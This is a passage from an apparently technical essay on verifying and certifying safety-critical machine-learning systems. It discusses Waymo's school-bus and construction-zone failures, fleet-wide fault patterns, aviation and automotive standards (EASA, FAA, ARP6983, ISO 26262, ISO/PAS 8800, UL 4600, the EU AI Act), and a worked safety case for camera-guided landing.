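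On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. This is hard to reconcile with Austin's early counts unless many more incidents occurred elsewhere or after January, or NHTSA is counting a different set of incidents.

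Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times, 2026). That period includes the summer holidays, and a car is cited only if someone records and reports it. But at 0.4 citations a week, the chance of none in 20 school weeks is about 1 in 3,000. If the cameras and the police have been as active as before, Waymo's cars have probably improved again since the winter.

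### What failed, and what a proof could have caught

The autumn failure came from ranking two rules in the wrong order. The error did no visible harm until an update to the prediction software exposed it. The cars had recognised the buses well enough to stop or start stopping, so even a correct robustness proof for the camera network would not have revealed this error. A proof about the prediction network would have helped only if someone had thought to require that the network never predict movement for a bus with its stop arm out.

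The relevant property is a temporal rule for the whole car: once it has stopped for a school bus with active signals, it must stay stopped until the signals turn off. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so it had plenty of recordings to replay in simulation with the August release. Testing against this rule would probably have found the fault, and a safety filter enforcing the rule would have blocked the movement.

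That filter would fail in the January case if it relied on the assistant's answer to decide whether the signals were active. The assumption that failed was about the assistant's response, although the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. A proof about the network does not cover the answer of an assistant in Michigan. A safer design would let an assistant's answer prolong a stop, but would require a second assistant's agreement or clear camera evidence that the lights are off before the car could drive on. Some cars would then wait needlessly behind parked buses.

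### One fault in thousands of cars

In October 2025, NHTSA reported that the fleet had about 2,000 cars and drove 2 million miles a week, or 1,000 miles per car. A fault that appears once in a million miles would occur twice a week across the fleet, but only once in 19 years in any one car. Operators therefore have to pool data from many cars to see it.

Operators can limit the damage from faulty software by installing new releases on a few cars first, but rare faults get through this test. If only 5% of Austin's cars had run the August release, there would have been about one violation every 13 weeks instead of 1.5 a week.

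Shared software also produces failures in clusters. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026) quotes a filing that lists one case of a car driving into a closed freeway construction zone on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. If these events were independent and averaged one every five days, the chance of five or more on a given day would be below 1 in 400,000. The cars shared a fault, and several of them probably met the same conditions on 19 April. Waymo again attributed the failures partly to a wrong ranking, which put avoiding other freeway hazards above staying out of the zone.

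The fallback can also fail when many cars use it at once. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) describes how Waymo's cars froze and blocked traffic when a power failure in San Francisco left them without traffic lights in December 2025. A single stopped car is a nuisance, but an ambulance may be unable to get past hundreds of them. Remote assistance also has limited capacity. If 400 cars request help at once and 40 assistants each handle one request a minute, handling them all takes ten minutes.

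### Interactions, adaptation and feedback

Agents can also fail together, as in the bullwhip effect. Suppose every firm in a supply chain keeps one week's demand in stock, so it orders what it just sold, plus any increase in sales since the week before or minus any decrease. Retail demand rises from 100 to 110 units and stays there. In the first week, the shop orders 120, the wholesaler 140 and the distributor 180, and the factory makes 260. In the second week, they order 110, 100 and 60, and the factory makes nothing.

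Each stage in the chain doubles the swing in orders it receives. A useful signal is the ratio of the swings in a firm's outgoing orders to the swings in its incoming orders. If this ratio stays above 1 along the chain, the chain is unstable. The remedy is to change the rules of interaction, for example by giving every firm the retail figures and capping how fast orders may change. Dai and colleagues make the same argument for vehicles that negotiate right of way, which can deadlock if the rules are badly designed.

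People also adapt. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's school district urged its bus drivers to take extra care when they see a Waymo near a stop. Their caution protects children, but it also makes the cars look safer than they are. Remote assistants who see hundreds of harmless scenes a day may start to answer from habit, which is a reason to mix in test questions with known answers.

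Finally, the system's own actions change the data it later learns from. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, describe a cycle in which data gathered in operation is used to train new models. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 80, 100 or 120 units and a shop stocks 100. Its sales will be 80, 100 or 100, an average of 93. If it retrains on those sales and stocks 93, average sales fall to 89, and the stock drifts down towards 80 although demand never changed. Recording unmet demand would prevent this.

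### When to narrow the domain, fall back or stop

An operator should narrow the domain when failures share a condition that it can recognise in advance and keep the system away from. Waymo did this on the day of the flood incident by restricting service at times and places with a high risk of flooding on fast roads. It also restricted freeway driving while it worked on the construction-zone fault, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Failures around school buses fit this pattern too, because the buses run at known hours. Under the district's demand, Waymo would have lost just over eight hours of service a day, including both rush hours, but avoiding streets with bus stops at those times might have reduced service much less.

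Switching to a fallback is appropriate when a single machine detects a problem on the spot, such as a disagreement between its camera and radar, provided the fallback doesn't depend on the failed part. Before many machines fall back at once, the operator should know where they will all stop.

Stopping the whole fleet is right when the possible harm is severe and the operator either doesn't know the cause or can't keep the system away from the conditions that trigger it. If a recent update introduced the fault, returning to the previous release may be enough, although that also brings back any faults the update fixed.

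Before resuming service, an operator also needs to show that violations have become rare. Showing with 95% confidence that they have fallen below 0.15 a week, a tenth of Austin's rate, takes about 20 school weeks without a violation. The operator can't collect that evidence while its cars stay away from buses, so it would have to run them with safety drivers aboard or stage encounters on a test track.

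## Putting the evidence together for certification

A robotaxi operator in the United States can largely decide for itself when its cars are safe enough to return to service, whereas an aircraft maker needs a regulator to accept its evidence first. That evidence usually includes proofs, test results and records of how engineers worked, and someone has to judge whether, together, they support the safety claim.

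### Who certifies what

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) defines certification as written confirmation from an independent body that something meets a stated set of requirements. A network verifier's "certificate" establishes only that one property holds for one network file, under the verifier's assumptions.

An independent assessor can judge whether a component and the process that produced it conform to a standard. A regulator approves a whole product for a particular use. Approval for a camera system that helps pilots land by day doesn't extend to landing at night without a pilot, even if the network is the same.

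Durand and colleagues explain that standards bodies such as SAE International and EUROCAE write aviation standards that have no legal force of their own. The regulator recognises a standard as an acceptable way to show compliance with regulations, then agrees with each applicant how to apply it. A supplier that claims to comply with a standard may therefore have no regulatory approval.

### Why software assurance doesn't fit trained weights

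DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires more evidence the more harm a failure could cause, from level D (minor) up to level A (catastrophic). Engineers must trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of that code and the test results. They must also trace the code back to the requirements, to show that no code lacks one.

A neural network's behaviour comes from its weights, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. The code can be identical for a network that finds runways and one that finds cats, so an auditor could trace every line correctly without learning whether the system can find a runway.

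Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. For ordinary software, engineers measure how much of the code their tests have exercised, because unexercised code may hide a fault. But every input to a network passes through all its layers. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that a single test case can therefore give 100% coverage.

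Durand and colleagues propose tracing data instead of code. Engineers would put every image and label under version control, and a separate team would keep a "certification set" that developers never see. Applicants would have to preserve that set and everything needed to rebuild the model, but they wouldn't have to explain its inner layers. Durand and colleagues compare this to qualifying hardware, where the manufacturer tests a part against its required performance. This approach makes the choice of test data extremely important, because the evidence won't cover anything the certification set leaves out.

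### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) started with general guidance. EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels of AI, according to the human's role:

- At level 0, the system processes information without any link to a decision.
- At level 1, it assists a person.
- At level 2, it acts under human oversight.
- At level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

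The guidance centres on "learning assurance", which is evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the main objectives require applicants to test on independent data, quantify how far performance could fall on new inputs, and show that moving the model from the training computer to the aircraft doesn't degrade it. EASA will initially accept only models trained offline on labelled examples, and none in level A or B items.

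Most of this is still guidance or proposals. EASA published its current concept paper, Issue 2, in March 2024. In June 2026 it released a proposed Issue 3, which adds level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, and it took comments until 12 August. The first proposed rules date from November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation. Meanwhile, EASA writes special conditions for each early application.

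The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started from individual applications. Its 2024 roadmap separates "learned" systems, whose weights stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing, and starts with learned systems in low-risk roles. The FAA and the applicant settle novel questions in an "issue paper". Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency expects evidence about the deployed system itself, including its expected error, sensitivity to small input changes, behaviour outside the operating domain and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

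A joint SAE–EUROCAE committee is writing a standard that both regulators could recognise, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The usual development process is V-shaped, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The standard extends it into a W, in which engineers first specify, train and verify the model, then implement it and verify the result. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits the first issue to fixed models trained on labelled data, at level C or below, so applicants can't use it if the hazard analysis calls for level A or B. The first issue also leaves out information security and human factors.

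The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then planned to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. EASA worries that the standard will arrive too late for its rulemaking, and the FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model.

### Road vehicles and the EU AI Act

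Four documents cover most of the ground for cars:

- **ISO 26262** deals with hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, and grades them from A to D, with D the most demanding. (Aviation runs its letters the other way.)
- **ISO 21448** deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction, as when a camera network works exactly as trained and still misses a pedestrian in low sun.
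- **ISO/PAS 8800**, published in December 2024, applies the ideas of both to AI components. It covers their safety requirements, their data and the argument that they are safe enough.
- **UL 4600** asks the developer of an autonomous product for a complete safety case, a structured argument with evidence, and for independent assessment of it. It sets no pass mark for the vehicle's performance.

Tambon and colleagues criticised an early version of ISO 21448 because it gave no strict criteria for problems such as unfamiliar inputs or adversarial examples. ISO/PAS 8800 gives engineers much more guidance, but they still have to choose and justify the thresholds for their own system. Complying with any of the four documents does not authorise a vehicle to drive.

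Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, but it sets no numerical thresholds. These systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans, and developers must address inputs crafted to mislead the model.

These duties now start later than planned. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The listed uses include safety components in electricity supply, so the earlier date would apply to a neural network that controls part of a grid. The direct duties mostly don't apply to cars and aircraft. EU lawmakers must instead take the Act's requirements into account when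 they write rules for those sectors, which is the purpose of EASA's November 2025 proposal.

### Where formal methods count

None of these regimes requires a formal proof about a neural network.

| Regime | Status in late 2026 | Role of formal proof for a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance | Issue 2 published; Issue 3 and the first rules are proposals | Possible evidence for some objectives |
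| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | Unsettled until publication |
| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024; decisions case by case | Open to agreement with each applicant |
| ISO 26262 | In use | Recommended for some conventional software |
| ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2022 and 2024 | Optional |
| UL 4600 | In use | Optional evidence in the safety case |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Not mentioned |

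Safety standards already recognise formal methods for conventional software. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets applicants replace some tests with proofs. ISO 26262 rates formal verification of software units as "recommended", one step below "highly recommended", at its two highest safety integrity levels.

ForMuLA, a joint project of EASA and Collins Aerospace, offers the clearest prospect of formal methods helping to certify neural networks. EASA reports that these methods can help meet several objectives of its Issue 2 guidance, including those on stability, robustness and intended behaviour. The project demonstrated this on a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, which makes it a much easier case than a network that acts in flight.

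### A short safety case for landing by camera

Suppose a camera network estimates how far an aircraft is from the runway centreline, and the autopilot steers by that estimate. The claim is that below 200 feet the aircraft is never more than 12 metres off the centreline unless it has already started a go-around (breaking off the landing and climbing away).

The hazard analysis sets the acceptable risk. The limit that Durand and colleagues used for their runway detector, 1 missed runway in 10,000 approaches, is much looser than the 1 in a billion that their illustrative hazard table sets for a wrong pitch angle. The detector gets the looser limit because it doesn't operate the aircraft's controls directly and conventional systems monitor its output. The example uses the same limit of 1 in 10,000, and its other numbers are invented:

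| Evidence | What it establishes | Chance that it doesn't hold, per approach |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical bound: 30,000 independent approaches | The camera's error is at most 4 m | 1 in 10,000 |
| Network proof | Sensor noise and rounding add at most 1 m | 1 in 100,000 (noise above the proven limit) |
| Closed-loop proof | With an error of at most 5 m, the aircraft stays within 12 m | 1 in 100,000 (wind above the assumed limit) |
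| Run-time filter | The aircraft goes around if the camera and satellite positions differ by more than 3 m | 1 in 100 (satellite position wrong by more than 2 m) |

The network proof has to hold for every possible image, not just those near the test images, so engineers would need a network designed to have limited sensitivity. The filter works because a camera error above 5 metres must show up as a difference of more than 3 metres whenever the satellite position is right to within 2. (The aircraft can't simply steer by satellite, because interference can corrupt the signal.)

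Without the filter, the aircraft is safe if the first three rows all hold. The chance that at least one of them doesn't is at most the sum of their failure probabilities, however the failures are related:

0.0001 + 0.00001 + 0.00001 = 0.00012.

This exceeds the limit of 0.0001, even though each piece of evidence looked good enough by itself. With the filter, a large camera error does harm only if the satellite position is also wrong. The filter doesn't help against strong wind, so that term stays as it was:

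(0.0001 + 0.00001) × 0.01 + 0.00001 = 0.0000111.

That is about 1 in 90,000, well within the limit, provided the go-around is safe. The 4-metre bound and the satellite figure each come from a sample and hold with 95% confidence, so the engineers can be at least 90% confident that both are right. The wind and noise figures would need separate evidence.

The multiplication is the weak point because it uses the satellite position's failure rate on all approaches, 1 in 100, when it should use the rate on approaches where the camera is wrong. If a common cause makes the satellite position wrong on 1 in 10 of those approaches, the total roughly doubles to 0.000021. If the satellite position is always wrong when the camera is, the filter gives no benefit and the total returns to 0.00012.

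A shared mistake can also go undetected at every step. Suppose the satellite antenna is 3 metres to one side of the camera, and someone enters that offset with the wrong sign. Every position used to label the training and test images is then wrong by 6 metres. The network learns the shift, the tests show no error because they use the same labels, and the filter detects no disagreement because it uses the same offset. The closed-loop proof guarantees only that the aircraft stays within 12 metres of a line that is 6 metres from the centreline, so the aircraft can be 18 metres off. An independent survey of a few landings would reveal the mistake.

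The four pieces of evidence share other assumptions. The tests and the network proof assume that the aircraft runs the same weights that engineers examined. All four assume that the aircraft stays in its operating domain. Since few applicants could fly 30,000 test approaches, most of the statistical evidence would come from a simulator. If engineers take the wind model for the closed-loop proof from the same simulator, an error in that model weakens two rows of the table.

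### What regulators have approved

In civil aviation, no regulator appears to have publicly approved a learned component with authority over an aircraft's flight. Collins Aerospace has made the most progress with the FAA, on a small network that recommends cruising altitudes. The network replaces a slower calculation and is assigned design assurance level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA approved an issue paper on how Collins can show compliance, using evidence about the operating domain, the training data and process, and test results. The FAA's approval of the issue paper is not approval of the product, and a tool that only gives advice is an easy first case.

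Daedalean, a Swiss company, wanted a higher level of approval for a camera system that detects other aircraft. AIN (2025) reported in June that the company was seeking level C approval from both regulators, had completed two of four audits and expected certification by the end of the year. No announcement of an approval seems to have followed. AOPA reported that Destinus was to acquire Daedalean and planned to use its technology in unmanned aircraft. Even if approved, the system would warn a pilot rather than steer the aircraft.

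Learned components already have safety authority on the road. Many cars use trained networks to recognise pedestrians in camera images and can brake automatically without waiting for the driver. In Europe, authorities approve these emergency braking systems under UN Regulation 152. They review the manufacturer's safety documentation and test the car on a track against dummy vehicles and pedestrians. They approve the braking function as installed in that type of car, and don't certify the network separately. Tests at a few speeds with a few targets can't establish a worst-case guarantee, but the driver remains responsible, and without the system the car would have no automatic braking.

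Driverless cars have much more authority, but the United States has no equivalent federal approval for them. Manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet federal standards, which regulators wrote mainly with human drivers in mind. States decide whether to permit driverless operation. The public evidence for Waymo's safety is therefore mostly its record on the road and its own safety argument. I know of no approval of a car or aircraft that rested mainly on a formal proof about a neural network.

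### How much of the case proofs should carry

Supporters of formal methods argue that testing can't show that a system meets the most demanding targets. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in a billion approaches would take about 3 billion approaches without a failure. No flight-test programme could fly that many, and a simulator would need to be accurate about events far rarer than any it was checked against. Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore make a proof the core of the safety case for very capable systems.

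Durand and colleagues reply that formal verifiers are too slow and handle too few kinds of network to be useful for real aircraft vision. They also note that most proofs cover small changes to individual pixels, although changes in brightness or scale are more likely problems. They prefer statistical testing, which treats the network as a black box and works for any design.

Much of the industry would emphasise behaviour and experience. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, Ford, a speaker from Collins, argues that engineers should verify a function by what it does and how it affects safety, whether or not it contains a neural network. AIA, the US aerospace industry association, wants regulators to build on existing rules and begin with lower-risk uses. Starting with those uses is a sensible way to gain experience, but years of safe altitude advice from one network would provide little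 evidence about another that lands the aircraft.

Other approaches to certification rely on the development process, as DO-178C does. Following that standard doesn't give software a failure probability, even at level A. Regulators accept the process because decades of flying suggest that it works, and because reviewers can read the code. Learned components don't yet have that record, and reviewers can't yet read them as they read code. The FAA once proposed an alternative, the Overarching Properties, which require developers to show that the intended behaviour is right, that the implementation delivers it, and that nothing extra in the implementation could do harm. Tambon and colleagues found that the properties hadn't been widely adopted, partly because they offered no clear checklist.

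The landing example suggests that the dispute is partly about where to use each method. Proofs are most valuable for the filter and the control loop, which are small enough to verify and have properties that engineers can state exactly. Nobody can state exactly what a runway looks like in pixels, so evidence of the camera's accuracy has to come from testing. Combining proofs and tests in this way can work for a limit of 1 in 10,000. For 1 in a billion, the camera tests could supply only a small part of the safety case, and nearly all the protection would have to come from independent conventional systems. For that reason, I think the regulators are right to refuse to start with levels A and B.

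### Questions for any claimed guarantee

EASA suggests questions that authorities can put to applicants about the system's purpose, data, human role and monitoring. An assessor faced with a proof or a probability needs some sharper ones as well:

1. What exactly can't happen, and in what use of the product? What should nobody use it for?
2. Which conditions does the guarantee cover, and what keeps the system inside them?
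3. Could a useless or dangerous component satisfy the same property?
4. Is the result a worst case, a probability or an average? If it is a probability, is it per hour, per mile or per use, and with what confidence?
5. Does the proof cover the network alone or the whole control loop? How long a period does it cover, and what update rate does it assume?
6. Are the weights, number format and preprocessing on the device the ones that engineers verified?
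7. Who chose the test data, and had the developers seen any of it? How do the applicants know that it resembles real use?
8. Wherever the argument multiplies two failure probabilities, what shows that the failures are independent? Do the two pieces of evidence use the same sensor, labels, map or simulator?
9. What happens when the run-time check rejects every action, or when its own sensor fails?
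10. If a person is part of the protection, can that person realistically notice the problem and act in time?
11. Which changes to the weights, hardware or operating domain would void the guarantee, and who decides whether to repeat the work?
12. Can the assessor rerun the proof and choose new tests, or only read the applicant's report of them?
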